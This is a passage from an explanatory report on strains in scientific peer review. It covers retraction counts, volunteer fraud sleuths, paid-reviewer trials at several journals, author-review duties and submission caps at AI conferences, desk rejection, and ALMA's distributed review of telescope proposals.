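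The total number of retractions depends on what is counted. *Linking citation and retraction data reveals the demographics of scientific retractions* (2025) started with 55,237 database entries and kept 39,468 after removing entries that were not retractions, retractions that were clearly not the authors' fault, and papers missing from the citation database Scopus. The Problematic Paper Screener, a website that searches the literature for signs of fraud, lists over 134,000 "annulled" papers because it also counts papers that publishers withdrew or removed.

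The yearly count of retractions peaked in 2023 at more than 10,000, according to *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (2026). Most of that year's retractions came from Hindawi, an open-access publisher that the larger publisher Wiley had bought in 2021. Hindawi ran many special issues, which are collections of papers on one theme handled by a guest editor. Paper mills had exploited these issues and manipulated their peer review, and Hindawi retracted thousands of papers in bulk once it discovered this. The peak therefore shows when Hindawi cleaned up, and most of the papers had been published earlier.

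Oransky compares the long rise in retractions to cancer screening, which finds more cases because more people are looking. Readers now have better software for comparing images and text, and more papers are online. Fraud may have increased as well, since paper mills accounted for about a fifth of the retractions in health and life sciences between 2016 and 2025. Retraction counts alone can't distinguish better detection from more fraud.

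About 0.2% of papers are now retracted, according to *Retraction data are still useless* (2026). The lowest rough estimate of the share of papers that reach a wrong conclusion is about 1%, five times as high.

### The people who look for errors

A few people known as sleuths, mostly volunteers, do much of the searching. The psychologist Dorothy Bishop, who blogs as deevybee, measured their influence in *The role of PubPeer in retractions of highly-cited articles* (deevybee, 2026). She read the PubPeer pages of the 800 papers with at least 100 citations that publishers had retracted between 2021 and 2025, to see whether the first comment came before the retraction. She had expected earlier comments on 10% to 20% of the papers and found them on 58%. The ten most active commenters with stable names had written the first comment on 27% of all 800 papers.

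PubPeer's own figures give a lower share across all retractions. Of the 59,843 papers that journals have retracted since the site opened, 20,784 (35%) had earlier comments on PubPeer. The mass retractions probably explain much of the difference, since a publisher that retracts thousands of papers at once will include many that no outsider had criticised. An earlier comment didn't necessarily cause the retraction, because the journal may have heard of the problem from someone else. Bishop argues that comments on papers that are later retracted are usually sound, since journals are slow to retract and worry about lawsuits from authors.

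Sleuths have different specialities. Bik left her job in industry in 2019 to search for duplicated images full time. The biologist Sholto David also works on images. In January 2024 he published a blog post about papers from the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston, and within weeks the institute was seeking to retract six papers and correct 31. The behavioural scientists Uri Simonsohn, Leif Nelson and Joe Simmons look for anomalies in data and publish them on their blog, Data Colada.

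Other sleuths search with software. The Problematic Paper Screener, which the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac developed with colleagues, looks for "tortured phrases", odd synonyms that authors substitute to get copied text past plagiarism detectors. One paper used "savvy lattices" for smart grids. Retraction Watch reported that IOP Publishing recently retracted nearly 100 conference papers that contained such phrases. A program can find them across millions of papers with almost no effort, but an editor still has to examine each flagged paper.

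### From suspicion to outcome

Data Colada's best-known case concerned Francesca Gino, a professor at Harvard Business School who studied honesty. In 2021 the three bloggers examined several papers she had co-authored, and that autumn they took their concerns to Harvard. The data for one of the studies were online in an Excel file. Excel keeps a hidden record of the order in which it calculates formulas, and this record suggested that someone had moved several rows of data from one experimental group to another.

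Harvard's investigation lasted until 2023. That June, the school put Gino on unpaid leave, and Data Colada published its evidence in four posts. Gino, who denies wrongdoing, sued Harvard and the three bloggers in August for $25 million. Supporters raised more than $300,000 for the bloggers' legal defence. A federal judge dismissed her defamation claims in September 2024, and Harvard revoked her tenure in May 2025, about three and a half years after the first complaint.

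This case was unusually favourable to the accusers. The data were public, the university investigated, and the accusers were tenured professors whose supporters would pay their lawyers. The judge also ruled early, before the much more expensive stages of a lawsuit. A graduate student who published the same evidence would have faced the same claim with fewer protections. Brookes closed his blog in early 2013 after legal threats.

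Most complaints concern less famous people and attract no press coverage. Lisa Lobry de Bruyn, an agricultural researcher in Australia, co-authored a 2023 paper on forest management in Bangladesh. In October 2025 another journal published an article on soil conservation in China whose methods and figures she considered remarkably similar to those in her paper. She wrote to the editors of both journals on 2 December. Elsevier was still investigating in November 2026, according to Retraction Watch, although the comparison required only the two published articles.

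Papers can go uninvestigated for many years. *Mistakes Happen in Research But Corrections Often Don't* (2023) reports that in late 2022 Stanford University began investigating its president, the neuroscientist Marc Tessier-Lavigne, over papers published between 1999 and 2008 that allegedly contained altered images. He resigned in 2023.

### What outsiders can and can't see

PubPeer has received more than half a million comments in its 14 years, or about 36,000 a year. Even if every comment concerned a different paper, they would cover less than 1% of the articles journals publish each year, and the true share is lower because many papers have several comments. Ortega and Delgado-Quirós removed 13% of the PubPeer posts they had collected because bots had written them, including automatic reports from statcheck, the program that recalculates p-values.

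Publishers could easily check this volume of comments. Bishop estimates that an employee could check each day's new posts in about 40 minutes, or roughly 170 hours a year. Investigating them takes more work, because someone has to obtain the data, hear from the authors and defend the decision. Authors also have strong reasons to resist. About 46% stop publishing around the time one of their papers is retracted, according to Retraction Watch's *How do retractions impact researchers’ career paths and collaborations?*, though some of them may have been leaving research anyway.

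The kinds of error sleuths find depend on what outsiders can see. Among the 17,244 papers whose comments Ortega and Delgado-Quirós classified, 64% had comments about manipulated data or images. Only 7% had comments about flawed methods, and 2% about honest errors, though honest errors are surely far more common than that. Anyone with the article can see a duplicated image, and PubPeer's rules favour evidence that other readers can verify, but readers cannot check the authors' code for mistakes unless the authors share it.

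Competently fabricated data are also hard to spot. In October 2026 *Science Translational Medicine* retracted a 2022 paper on covid vaccines after an investigation found that a former PhD student had fabricated data in one figure and falsified images in another. The investigators couldn't check some of the other experiments because the original data and samples no longer existed. Researchers had cited the paper 83 times by then.

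Papers in prestigious journals also receive more scrutiny. The highest-ranked quarter of journals publish about 44% of articles but had 79% of the papers that PubPeer users criticised. Their papers may contain more manipulation, because publishing there brings larger rewards. But these papers also have more readers, and an obvious error can remain for decades in a paper that few people read.

### Paying people to find errors

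Some psychologists want to replace this haphazard searching with paid work. Malte Elson of the University of Bern and his colleagues started the ERROR project in February 2024, modelled on the "bug bounties" that software companies pay people who find security flaws. The project selects highly cited psychology papers and pays a reviewer to check the code, statistics and references.

Nature Careers' *Cash for catching scientific errors* reports that a reviewer earns up to 1,000 Swiss francs for a paper, plus a bonus that rises with the severity of the errors, up to 2,500 francs. The authors receive 250 francs for sharing their data and answering questions, and another 250 if the reviewer finds only minor errors or none. The university provided 250,000 francs over four years for a planned 100 papers, or 2,500 francs (about $2,900) per paper.

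The first review appeared in May 2024. Russ Poldrack, a cognitive neuroscientist at Stanford, checked a 2018 paper by Jan Wessel of the University of Iowa that drew on many earlier studies. He checked a tenth of those studies and found minor errors in how Wessel had recorded them. A second check of the data found more errors but also introduced new ones, according to The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders*. The journal's editor saw no need for a correction. Wessel ran a simulation and estimated a 96% chance that at least one error remained.

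Getting authors to cooperate was a bigger obstacle than money. By August 2024 the team had selected 134 papers, but authors had agreed to a review of only 17. At that rate it would need to select about 790 papers to get agreement for 100. Some authors had lost their data, and others said legal restrictions prevented them from sharing the files. Authors who agree are likely to be more careful than those who ignore the request, so the reviews will probably understate the number of errors in psychology papers. The team also struggled to find reviewers, since those with the right skills were often junior researchers who feared offending senior colleagues.

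At $2,900 a paper, checking every journal article published in 2020 would have cost about $13.6 billion, and checking only the most heavily used 1% about $136 million. Research funders could afford the smaller sum, and Elson has tried to persuade them to pay for such checks. They could also solve the problem of consent by requiring grant recipients to hand over their data.

### Whether use does the checking

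The first premise of the bottleneck argument is that experts need to check research before other people rely on it. Checking only the most heavily used papers fits an older objection to that premise. Richard Smith, the former *BMJ* editor, has argued that journals should publish first and let readers judge papers afterwards, because refereeing is slow and misses too much. The psychologist Adam Mastroianni, who called peer review a failed experiment in a 2022 essay, adds that science advances through its best work. On this view, a bad paper does little harm if nobody builds on it, and researchers who try to will find that it doesn't hold up. The immunologist Mark Hanson told Bradford that "the community just moves on from bad studies and bad information".

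Reviewers may spend most of their hours on papers that will never matter. Peer review takes about 28 hours for each published article (131 million hours divided by 4.7 million articles), including reviews of rejected papers. A thorough reanalysis like those Brodeur's teams did in economics takes roughly 104 hours. In the same total time, researchers could reanalyse the 27% of papers that people use most, and would find many errors that referees miss. Nobody knows at publication which papers those will be, but they become easier to identify as other researchers cite them.

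People found some well-known errors by using the published work, including Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet error and Voevodsky's false lemma. But the spreadsheet error took three years to find and the false lemma at least six, and by then other people had relied on both papers. Elson uses the spreadsheet case to argue against relying on such discoveries, because science shouldn't depend on a student happening to choose the right paper.

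Ordinary scientific criticism also seems to correct the record less than the sleuths do. *PubPeer and Self-Correction of Science* (2023) cites a comparison in which PubPeer comments contributed more to corrections than negative citations, where later papers criticise an earlier one. A laboratory that fails to build on a result usually drops the project without publishing the failure, and the next laboratory repeats the attempt. Jennifer Byrne, a cancer researcher at the University of Sydney who investigates suspect papers, told Bradford that this waste of time and resources is the main damage such papers do.

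Researchers do not reliably stop citing a paper after a journal retracts it. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) took a random sample of 400 papers that had been retracted at least two years earlier. Of these, 53% were cited a year or more after retraction, although some of those citations may have been critical. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (2025) found that when editors did not quickly fix a citation of a retracted paper, it remained for a median of 3.68 years.

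The main reply to Smith and Mastroianni is that readers are short of time too. Most papers have few readers, and fewer still who would repeat the work. Those readers are largely the same experts whom editors invite as reviewers. If the number of papers doubles and experts read for as many hours as before, each paper gets half as much attention on average. Checking papers after publication therefore doesn't add expert time, though it can usefully direct that time to the papers people use. Someone still has to pay for the checks or volunteer to do them, and at present few people do either.

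Using published results also tests some of them far better than others. A mathematician who applies a false theorem may reach a contradiction, and a chemist whose reaction fails will know the same day. A doctor who prescribes a drug based on a fabricated trial gets no such signal, because some patients recover and others don't whether or not the drug works.

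## Getting more reviewing time: pay, obligations and a wider pool

Checking papers after publication does not add expert time. To try to get more, some journals now pay reviewers, large computer science conferences require authors to review, and editors in many fields are looking for reviewers among people who were not invited before.

### Why researchers review for nothing

*Towards A Sustainable Future for Peer Review in Software Engineering* (Parra, Haiduc and colleagues, 2026) reports that many reviewers accept requests out of a sense of professional duty. Early-career researchers also review to learn what makes a paper good enough for a leading venue. Achim cites a 2007 survey in which reviewers named a paper's expected contribution to its field as one of their main reasons for accepting. Reviewing does little for a career, and many universities hardly count it towards promotion. Software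 engineering conferences give awards to their best reviewers, but fewer than 3% of the winners have under five years' experience.

Pay could give people another reason to review, or it could weaken the reasons they already have, an effect economists call crowding out. Someone who reviews as a favour may, when offered $250, see the review as a job and judge it by the wage. At six hours a review, that is about $42 an hour, well below the $69 that Aczel and colleagues calculated for an American academic. A reviewer who helps because a journal would otherwise struggle also has less reason to help if the fee will attract someone else.

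In a 2013 laboratory experiment, Flaminio Squazzoni and colleagues tested whether material rewards crowd out referees' other motives for reviewing. Volunteers played a game modelled on peer review, and those acting as referees tended to review worse and less efficiently when they were rewarded. But the players had no professional duty to a field and did not need to understand a paper, so the result only suggests that rewards could have the same effect at a journal.

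### What happened when journals paid

Raj Chetty, Emmanuel Saez and László Sándor ran the best-designed trial, with 1,500 referees at the *Journal of Public Economics*, and published it in 2014. They randomly assigned each referee to one of four groups:

- a six-week deadline
- a four-week deadline
- a four-week deadline and a $100 gift card for meeting it
- a warning that the journal would publish how long each referee took

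The shorter deadline alone cut the median review time by about 12 days, at no cost to the journal. The gift card cut it by a further 8 days. Publishing the times had a smaller effect, mainly on tenured professors, who responded less to deadlines and money. The measures had little effect on how many people agreed to review or how good their reports were. After the payments ended, referees who had received them were no slower than those given only the four-week deadline, which is evidence against crowding out.

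*Critical Care Medicine*, a specialist medical journal, tested a larger payment between September 2023 and March 2024. *Effect of Monetary Incentives on Peer Review Acceptance and Completion*, by Cotton, Alam and colleagues, reports that the journal alternated every two weeks between invitations offering $250 and its usual letter. Of the 414 invitations with the offer, 206 (49.8%) led to a finished review, compared with 127 of 301 (42.2%) without it. Reviewers accepted 52.7% of the invitations with the offer and 47.8% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among reviewers who accepted, 94% of those offered payment finished the review, compared with 88% of the others.

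The journal paid $250 for each of the 206 reviews, including those it would have received anyway. Without payment, the 414 invitations would have produced about 175 reviews, so payment added about 31, at a cost of roughly $1,600 each (206 × $250 ÷ 31.3). The journal could have collected the same 206 reviews without paying by sending about 74 more invitations.

The largest effects come from *Biology Open*, whose publisher, The Company of Biologists, pays reviewers £220 per manuscript if they deliver a good report on time. In a pilot of 20 manuscripts in the second half of 2024, authors received a first decision in 4.6 working days on average, according to *Biology Open 2024*. The journal made paid review its default in spring 2025. Research Information's *Biology Open paid peer review model cuts times to five working days* reports that reviewers accepted 67% of paid invitations and 23% of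 conventional ones. Among those who accepted, 98% of paid reviewers and 87% of conventional reviewers finished their reviews. Editors therefore needed about 1.5 invitations for each paid review and 5 for each conventional one.

| | *Journal of Public Economics*, $100 | *Critical Care Medicine*, $250 | *Biology Open*, £220 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | random groups | alternating two-week blocks | two routes, not random |
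| Invitations accepted | little or no effect | 52.7% paid, 47.8% unpaid | 67% paid, 23% unpaid |
| Speed | median review 8 days faster | median review 11 days instead of 12 | first decision in 5.5 working days instead of 37.7 |
| Quality, as far as editors could judge | little or no effect | median score 75 out of 100 in both groups | fewer low-scoring reports |

Pay probably explains only part of the gap at *Biology Open*. The journal recruits its paid reviewers in advance, and researchers can apply to join through The Company of Biologists' *Fast & Fair peer review* page. People who have signed a contract to review will accept more invitations than people who receive one unexpectedly. The two routes also handled different papers. Gorelick (2026), in *Biology Open 2025*, explains that the conventional route received manuscripts for which the journal had no contracted expert, along with papers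 that its sister journals had rejected and passed on. Reviewers for the first group are likely to be harder to find whatever the journal pays.

Gorelick, who edits the journal, also gives figures for all its papers together, which avoids comparing two different sets of papers. The median time to a first decision after review fell from 39 days in 2024 to 8 days in 2025. However, the journal had introduced contracts, strict deadlines and payment together, and the economics trial suggests that deadlines alone can speed up reviews considerably. The journal also sent fewer papers to reviewers in 2025 than in 2024 (189, down from 208), so it has not yet tested the scheme under a rising load.

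The evidence on quality is thinner than the evidence on speed. Editors at *Critical Care Medicine* scored only 205 of the 333 reports. The median score was 75, which the scoring guide in Maslove and Cotton (2025), *Effect of incentives on peer review completion*, defines as comments that helped the editor reach a decision. The acceptance rate at *Biology Open* held steady at 33% to 35% over three years, and Gorelick argues that this shows the journal did not sacrifice rigour. But a journal could accept a third of its papers however carefully its reviewers read them. None of these trials used manuscripts with planted errors, so nobody knows whether paid reviewers catch more than the three in ten that unpaid reviewers caught at the *BMJ*.

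### What universal payment would cost

The cost of paying every journal reviewer is the fee per review multiplied by the 21.8 million reviews estimated for 2020. Rejected papers bring in no publication fee, so the last column divides the total by the 4.7 million published articles.

| Fee per review | Total per year | Per published article |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $2.2 billion | $464 |
| $250 | $5.5 billion | $1,159 |
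| $415 (six hours at the American academic wage) | $9.1 billion | $1,926 |

*Critical Care Medicine* paid only for a reviewer's first report on a paper. If every journal did the same, paying $250 for each of the 17.1 million eligible reviews would cost $4.3 billion, or about $909 per article. These totals exclude administration, which can cost more than the fees. EASE's *A step towards feasible payments for reviewers?* (2025) reports that the *Biology Open* pilot cost between £50,000 and £60,000 for 20 manuscripts, including £16,820 paid to reviewers. The rest went to staff, software and contracts, although some of those costs would not recur.

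Aczel and colleagues estimate the value of American reviewers' work at $1.5 billion a year. Slides by ASAPbio (2026), an organisation that promotes preprints, mistakenly give this figure for all reviewing, which would make universal payment look much cheaper. The slides also report that six big publishers collected $2.5 billion in charges to authors in 2023. That is less than half of what a $250 fee would cost across all journals.

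Publishers could absorb part of the cost. *Rising Publication Costs Strain Researchers* (Bradford) reports that some for-profit publishers have margins above 30%, and *Ending the Peer Review Crisis* (Pagliaro, Della Pina and Ciriminna, 2026) calls for them to share their revenue with reviewers. Researchers have also sued major publishers in the United States, alleging that they colluded to keep reviewers unpaid. The publishers replied in September 2026 that the case rests on ethical guidelines and does not show a conspiracy, according to *Academic Publishers Tell 2nd Circ. Antitrust Case Fell Short* (Perlman, 2026).

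Publishers would more likely pass the cost on. *Nature Communications* already charges authors $7,540 per article, so another $1,159 would raise its price by 15%, but the same sum would be a large increase for a cheap journal or one that charges authors nothing. Authors usually pay from grants, and the US National Institutes of Health has consulted on limiting how much grant money can be spent on publishing. Journal Metrics (2026), a website for medical authors, describes a proposal to set a higher limit for journals that pay reviewers and publish their reports. Without such an exception, a limit would make it harder for journals to recover the cost of paying reviewers.

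### Whether the hours are new

A professor who accepts $250 for a review has to take six hours from something else. If the hours come from evenings or committee work, science gains reviewing time. If they come from research, science gains reviews but loses some research. If they come from reviewing for another journal, total reviewing time stays the same. The economics trial found no slowdown in its referees' work for other journals, but it measured only speed and involved one journal. A journal that pays when its rivals do not can attract their reviewers, but it would lose that advantage if they all paid.

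Pay is more likely to add hours among people who currently do little reviewing. A fee of $250 for six hours is about 25% above the hourly value that Aczel and colleagues calculated for Chinese academics. Such a fee could also interest people with doctorates who have left universities and get no academic credit for reviewing. None of the trials tested either group separately.

Rohlfing (2026) objects that paid reviewers might agree to review papers they are not competent to judge, and doubts that higher fees would help with papers that a field undervalues for reasons unrelated to their quality. When *Scientific Reports* planned a fast track with paid reviewers, about 150 of its academic editors signed a resignation letter. Times Higher Education quoted the biologist Arne Traulsen, who feared that reviewers would take on as many papers as possible. Alex Holcombe, who later helped estimate the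 hours spent on reviewing, had worried about "reciprocity bias", in which reviewers return the favour of being paid by being kind to a paper.

To discourage reviewers from doing many careless reviews for the money, *Biology Open* doesn't pay for late or poor reports. But an editor has to judge each report before the journal pays, which takes up editors' time. Acceptance rates after review were almost the same on the paid and unpaid routes (59% and 61%), which is some evidence against reciprocity bias.

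### Making authors review

Conferences can ask authors for reviews instead of money. Parra and colleagues describe a common rule of thumb, "to review as much as you are reviewed", under which a paper with three reviewers would oblige its authors to write three reviews between them. Journals cannot enforce this because nobody tracks reviewing across venues. Editors in Australia complained of authors who had just published in their journal but "repeatedly refuse to review" for it, according to The Conversation's *The peer review system is breaking down*.

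A conference with one deadline and one submission system can enforce a rule that authors must review. ICLR, NeurIPS and ACL, the main conference on language processing, ask for one author of each submission to serve as a reviewer. ICLR and ACL accept only authors with a qualifying record, and one qualified author can cover several submissions. As a result, about a fifth of ICLR's 2026 submissions had no such reviewer, according to the conference's count, which Arbuzov and colleagues cite.

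The rule is attractive because reviewing capacity grows with submissions. Suppose each paper needs four reviews, four-fifths of papers bring a reviewer, and each of those reviewers writes four. Authors then supply 3.2 reviews per paper however many papers arrive, and the conference must find the other 0.8 elsewhere. For ICLR's 19,525 submissions in 2026, the shortfall would be about 15,600 reviews, or the work of about 3,700 extra reviewers at the average of 4.2 reviews each. For the 60,000 submissions reported for 2027, it would be 48,000 reviews, or about 11,400 extra reviewers. The actual shortfall is probably larger, because a reviewer who covers two submissions may not do twice the work. It will also grow if newcomers without a qualifying record write a growing share of the papers.

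Penalties make the duty to review harder to ignore. CVPR, a large computer vision conference, warned reviewers in 2025 that it could reject their papers if they behaved irresponsibly. Its chairs then desk-rejected 19 papers that they would otherwise have accepted, because an author of each had abandoned their reviews or submitted extremely poor ones. This also punished co-authors who may have done nothing wrong. Threats work better against missing reviews, which a program can count, than against superficial ones, which somebody has to read.

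Reluctant reviewers can now also meet a reviewing requirement by having a chatbot write the review. Parra and colleagues report that Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI text, classified over 15,000 of ICLR's 2026 reviews, about a fifth of the total, as entirely AI-generated. The software may be wrong about some of these, and volunteers use chatbots too, so the count does not show that mandatory reviewing caused the problem. But if the figure is roughly right, ICLR had far fewer hours of human reviewing than its four reviews per paper suggest.

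Many authors also lack the knowledge to review. Restricting reviewing to authors with a track record protects quality but leaves a fifth of submissions uncovered. Dropping the restriction would close that gap with inexperienced reviewers. Arbuzov and colleagues propose that every submission supply a reader regardless of experience, and their main simulations assume that these readers judge as well as today's reviewers. They acknowledge that nobody has measured whether they do.

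### Inviting people who were never asked

The under-invited regions in Publons' data are the largest known source of additional reviewers. Twenty journal editors who met in April 2026 described the same pattern in communication and political science, where invitations go repeatedly to a few visible scholars and miss capable people at smaller institutions. Neyazi and Lawrence, who organised the meeting, add that some editorial board members do little reviewing. The editors also said that reviewer-matching software often relies on researchers' self-chosen keywords and ignores their publications. Better matching would let editors find suitable reviewers in places where they know no one.

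Early-career researchers already do much of the reviewing, and some conferences have created formal roles for them. At MSR, a software engineering conference, two regular committee members and one junior member review each paper. Junior members see their colleagues' reviews and can get feedback on the ones they write. Regular members write a third fewer reviews as a result, although they spend some of the saved time on guidance. Parra and colleagues say this is an effective way to enlarge the pool of reviewers, but note that such programmes usually last a single cycle and reach few people.

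They also propose an online course with a quiz, a certificate and a public list of graduates that editors could search. The editors at the April meeting wanted training too, since most scholars learn to review informally. The *BMJ* trial of training gives little reason to expect large or lasting gains in error detection, so the public list may be more useful than the lessons.

Enlarging a committee does not always reduce each member's load. ASE, another software engineering conference, expanded its committee from 148 members to 326 between 2020 and 2025, but submissions rose from 408 to 1,136. At three reviews per paper, the average load rose from 8.3 papers per member to 10.5.

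Verma reports that AAAI, a general AI conference, tripled its committee to 28,000 members for 2026 while submissions doubled. The previous committee must have had about 9,300 members, so at least two-thirds of the new one had not served the year before. Even with the larger committee, the conference promised each paper only two human reviews and added a third review by AI.

There is no good measurement of how this affected the quality of human reviews. In a survey after the conference, authors, reviewers and chairs preferred the AI reviews to the human ones for technical accuracy and for suggestions. That could be because the human reviews were weak or because the AI reviews were strong, and without a similar survey from the year before, nobody can tell whether the human reviews had become worse. NeurIPS's decisions were about as consistent in its second committee experiment as in its first,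 but the experiments were seven years apart, so new reviewers had time to gain experience.

Suppose newcomers' scores are twice as noisy as those of experienced reviewers, which is only a guess. Under the formula for averaging reviews, the average score from one experienced reviewer and two newcomers would then correlate at 0.42 with the average from a similar trio, compared with 0.45 for two experienced reviewers and 0.55 for three. Adding two newcomers to an experienced reviewer would therefore help slightly less than adding a second experienced reviewer. A conference that triples its committee this way increases its capacity, but by much less than its headcount, and by less still if most newcomers are impressed by the same polished writing or skip the same difficult proofs.

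## Spending less reviewing time per paper: triage, submission limits and distributed review

Recruiting more reviewers increases capacity less than proportionally, so editors, conferences and funders have also tried to use fewer reviewing hours. Each of their methods saves time by leaving some material unread or undiscussed. They screen out weak papers early, limit how many papers an author may submit, have applicants review one another's proposals, or reuse existing reviews.

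### Stopping weak papers early

Desk rejection is the most common form of triage, a quick first check to decide which papers receive full review. In the estimate of reviewing hours for 2020, a rejected paper takes two reviews of six hours each, so rejecting it at the desk saves reviewers 12 hours. If the paper then goes to a journal that does review it, reviewers there do that work instead.

Editors sort papers better than chance, but they reject some of the most influential ones. Kyle Siler, Kirby Lee and Lisa Bero reported in *PNAS* in 2015 on 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals. The manuscripts that editors rejected without review later received fewer citations on average than those they sent to reviewers. But the journals rejected all 14 of the manuscripts that became the most cited, 12 of them without review. Full review might not have saved those 12, since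 reviewers' scores also predict citations poorly.

The AI conference AAAI has a more direct estimate of the loss. In 2021 it collected two reviews for each of 7,133 papers and rejected the 2,615 whose reviewers both recommended rejection with high confidence. The rest went on to receive at least four reviews. According to Arbuzov and colleagues, who summarise the trial, a paper rejected in the first round would have had a 2.9% chance of eventual acceptance, or about 76 lost papers in total. A paper that one NeurIPS committee rejected in 2021 had about a 15% chance of acceptance by the other committee, so papers with two confident rejections are clearly weaker than the average rejected paper. The two rounds needed about 23,300 reviews, 18% fewer than the roughly 28,500 needed to give every paper four. Authors whose papers were rejected in the first round had no chance to reply.

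In 2020, NeurIPS area chairs skimmed the submissions and rejected 11% without review to save reviewers' time. The conference dropped the practice the following year after negative feedback.

Reviewers can also screen papers by reading a summary first. In 2021, ASPLOS, a computer systems conference, asked authors for a two-page abstract that answered six set questions, such as what the problem was and what earlier work had missed. At least six reviewers read each abstract, and about 55% of papers advanced to full review. The chairs warned that a flawed paper with a strong abstract could get through. Full reviewers may still catch that paper, but they never see a good paper that was screened out for a weak abstract.

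The US National Science Foundation (NSF) made a similar change in two of its biology divisions in 2012. Applicants first sent four-page preliminary proposals, and panels rejected about three-quarters of them. Success rates for full proposals then rose from 15–17% to 28–34%, which meant that far fewer applicants wrote a full proposal that was then rejected. The change seems to have saved reviewers little work. Their workload fell by 26% in one division and 18% in the other, but it also fell by 24% in the comparison programmes.

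Some funders save effort by not trying to separate proposals that are nearly equal. The Swiss National Science Foundation uses a statistical model to estimate a range of plausible ranks for each proposal, and draws lots among those whose range overlaps the funding line. The lottery removes the reason to spend more time on close decisions, though it doesn't recover the hours reviewers have already spent.

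Language models can also screen submissions before human experts read them. At Agents4Science, a conference for papers with AI systems as their main authors, three models scored 253 submissions. Human experts read only the 79 that averaged at least 4 out of 6, and accepted 48 of them. This cut the experts' reading by more than two-thirds, but it does not show how many of the other 174 papers they would have accepted.

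### Limiting how many papers people submit

arXiv now rations submissions. Since 1 October 2026 each person may submit two new papers a calendar month, and may have no more than three under consideration at once, a limit that dates from 2024. arXiv calls the monthly cap temporary and says that AI tools have removed the old practical limit on how many papers one person can prepare, according to The Insider. Rejected papers count towards the two, because moderators spend time on those as well. A paper with several authors counts only against the person who uploads it, so five co-authors who took turns could still submit ten a month.

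arXiv has also made entry harder. Since January 2026, first-time submitters have needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field, where an email address at a reputable institution used to be enough, according to Library Learning Space (2026). Authors who submit unchecked AI output risk a year's suspension. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that the threshold is "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", for example a citation of a paper that does not exist.

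These rules save moderators minutes per paper and save referees no time. The rule that computer scientists must show proof of peer review for review articles and position papers probably adds to referees' work. 404 Media reported that arXiv was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, and a journal or conference must now review each one first.

Conferences have set their own caps. CVPR, the computer vision conference, introduced a limit of 25 papers per author in 2025 and has kept it for 2027. Its organisers expect every listed author to contribute significantly, and think 25 papers is ample for that. ICCV, another computer vision conference, set the same limit in 2025 and required every author to review. Since October 2026, ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions for the main language-processing conferences, has allowed each author up to 20 papers, with no more than five as first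 author.

ICLR adopted a cap of 20 papers per author for 2027. Its chairs write on the ICLR blog that they find it hard to imagine anyone contributing meaningfully to 20 papers, but they set the cap high to protect junior researchers, who can't control how many papers their supervisor joins. Fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded 20 the year before, so the cap can remove very few papers.

ICLR also limits submissions from new authors. Each person may appear on only one paper that has no qualified reviewer among its authors. A qualified reviewer must have at least one accepted paper at a major machine learning venue or a related one. ICLR rejects surplus papers at random until every author is within both limits. The chairs defend the rule with data from 2026, when about a fifth of submissions had no author on the reviewing committee. The conference desk-rejected a quarter of these and accepted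 the rest at about half the rate of other papers, though the chairs add that many were excellent.

The same data show that the rule can save only a limited amount of reviewing time. About 40% of the papers without a reviewer, or about 8% of all submissions, had authors who had submitted several such papers. The rule lets some of these through, so it would have stopped less than 8% of submissions in 2026. The chairs expect higher numbers for 2027.

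Arbuzov and colleagues tested submission limits in a simulated conference with three reviews per paper. They also tested two stricter limits that no conference has adopted.

| Limit | Submissions blocked | Reviewing hours saved | Top 3% of papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 91% |
| ICLR's new-author rule | 3.6% | about 4% | 89% |
| At least one author must have a past acceptance | 9.8% | 10% | 84% |
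| Lead authors submit only their two best papers | 24.4% | 24% | 89% |

Only the last limit saves much time, and it relies on authors judging their own papers better than a reviewer would. The other limits also don't improve selection. In the simulation, authors with a past acceptance are only about a tenth of a standard deviation better than the rest, because the same noisy reviews decided which authors were accepted. Newcomers make up 29% of the authors but lead 76% of the papers that ICLR's rule blocks.

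That result assumes that newcomers are as able as everyone else and that nobody submits low-effort papers. ICLR's acceptance rates suggest otherwise, so the rule probably blocks fewer good papers than the simulation implies. The small saving in hours doesn't depend on those assumptions. ICLR's submissions seem to have roughly tripled for 2027 with both limits in force.

ICLR's chairs acknowledge that the rule has side effects. It can restrict established researchers from other fields and junior researchers with several good papers that earlier reviewers handled badly. It also gives qualified reviewers a reason to sell or trade authorship, since adding a qualified reviewer as an author lifts the restriction on a paper.

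ICLR also discourages careless submissions by putting authors' reputations at risk. After the review, it publishes all submissions, including rejected and withdrawn papers, with their authors' names. This takes no reviewer time, but it deters only people who expect someone to look at their submissions.

A submission fee would limit submissions by price, and some economics and finance journals already charge one. To cover three two-hour reviews at the American academic wage of about $69 an hour, a conference would have to charge about $415 per submission. A much smaller fee could still deter someone who sends out many generated papers, because they would pay it for each one. It would also deter students and researchers in poorer countries, and the author of a good paper rejected by chance would have to pay again at every new venue. Organisers could waive the fee for each author's first paper,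 but a group could then avoid it by submitting papers under several names.

### Having applicants rank one another

Distributed review ties the number of reviewers to the number of submissions. The astronomer Michael Merrifield and the mathematician Donald Saari proposed it in 2009 for allocating telescope time. The largest user is ALMA, an array of radio telescopes in Chile, which has used it for nearly all its proposals since 2022. Carpenter and Corvillón (2026), in *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA*, describe the procedure:

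1. The leader of each proposal names a member of the team as a reviewer.
2. Software assigns that person ten proposals that match their expertise, and each proposal goes to ten reviewers.
3. The reviewer ranks the ten from best to worst and writes comments on each. If the reviewer doesn't finish, ALMA rejects the team's own proposal.
4. Reviewers can then read one another's anonymous comments and change their ranks, which they did in only 6.5% of cases.
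5. ALMA combines the ten ranks of each proposal into an overall list.

Before 2021, astronomers on panels of six to eight scored proposals separately and then met to discuss about 70% of them.

| | Panels, 2018 | Distributed review, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 1,818 | 1,595 |
| Reviewers | 146 | 1,106 |
| Reviews | 14,107 | 15,931 |
| Reviews per proposal | 7.8 | 10.0 |
| Reviews per reviewer | 97 | 14 |

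Under distributed review, the total number of reviews rose by 13%, while each reviewer's share fell by 85%. The savings came from meetings and travel, and from not having to persuade about 150 people to read nearly 100 proposals each.

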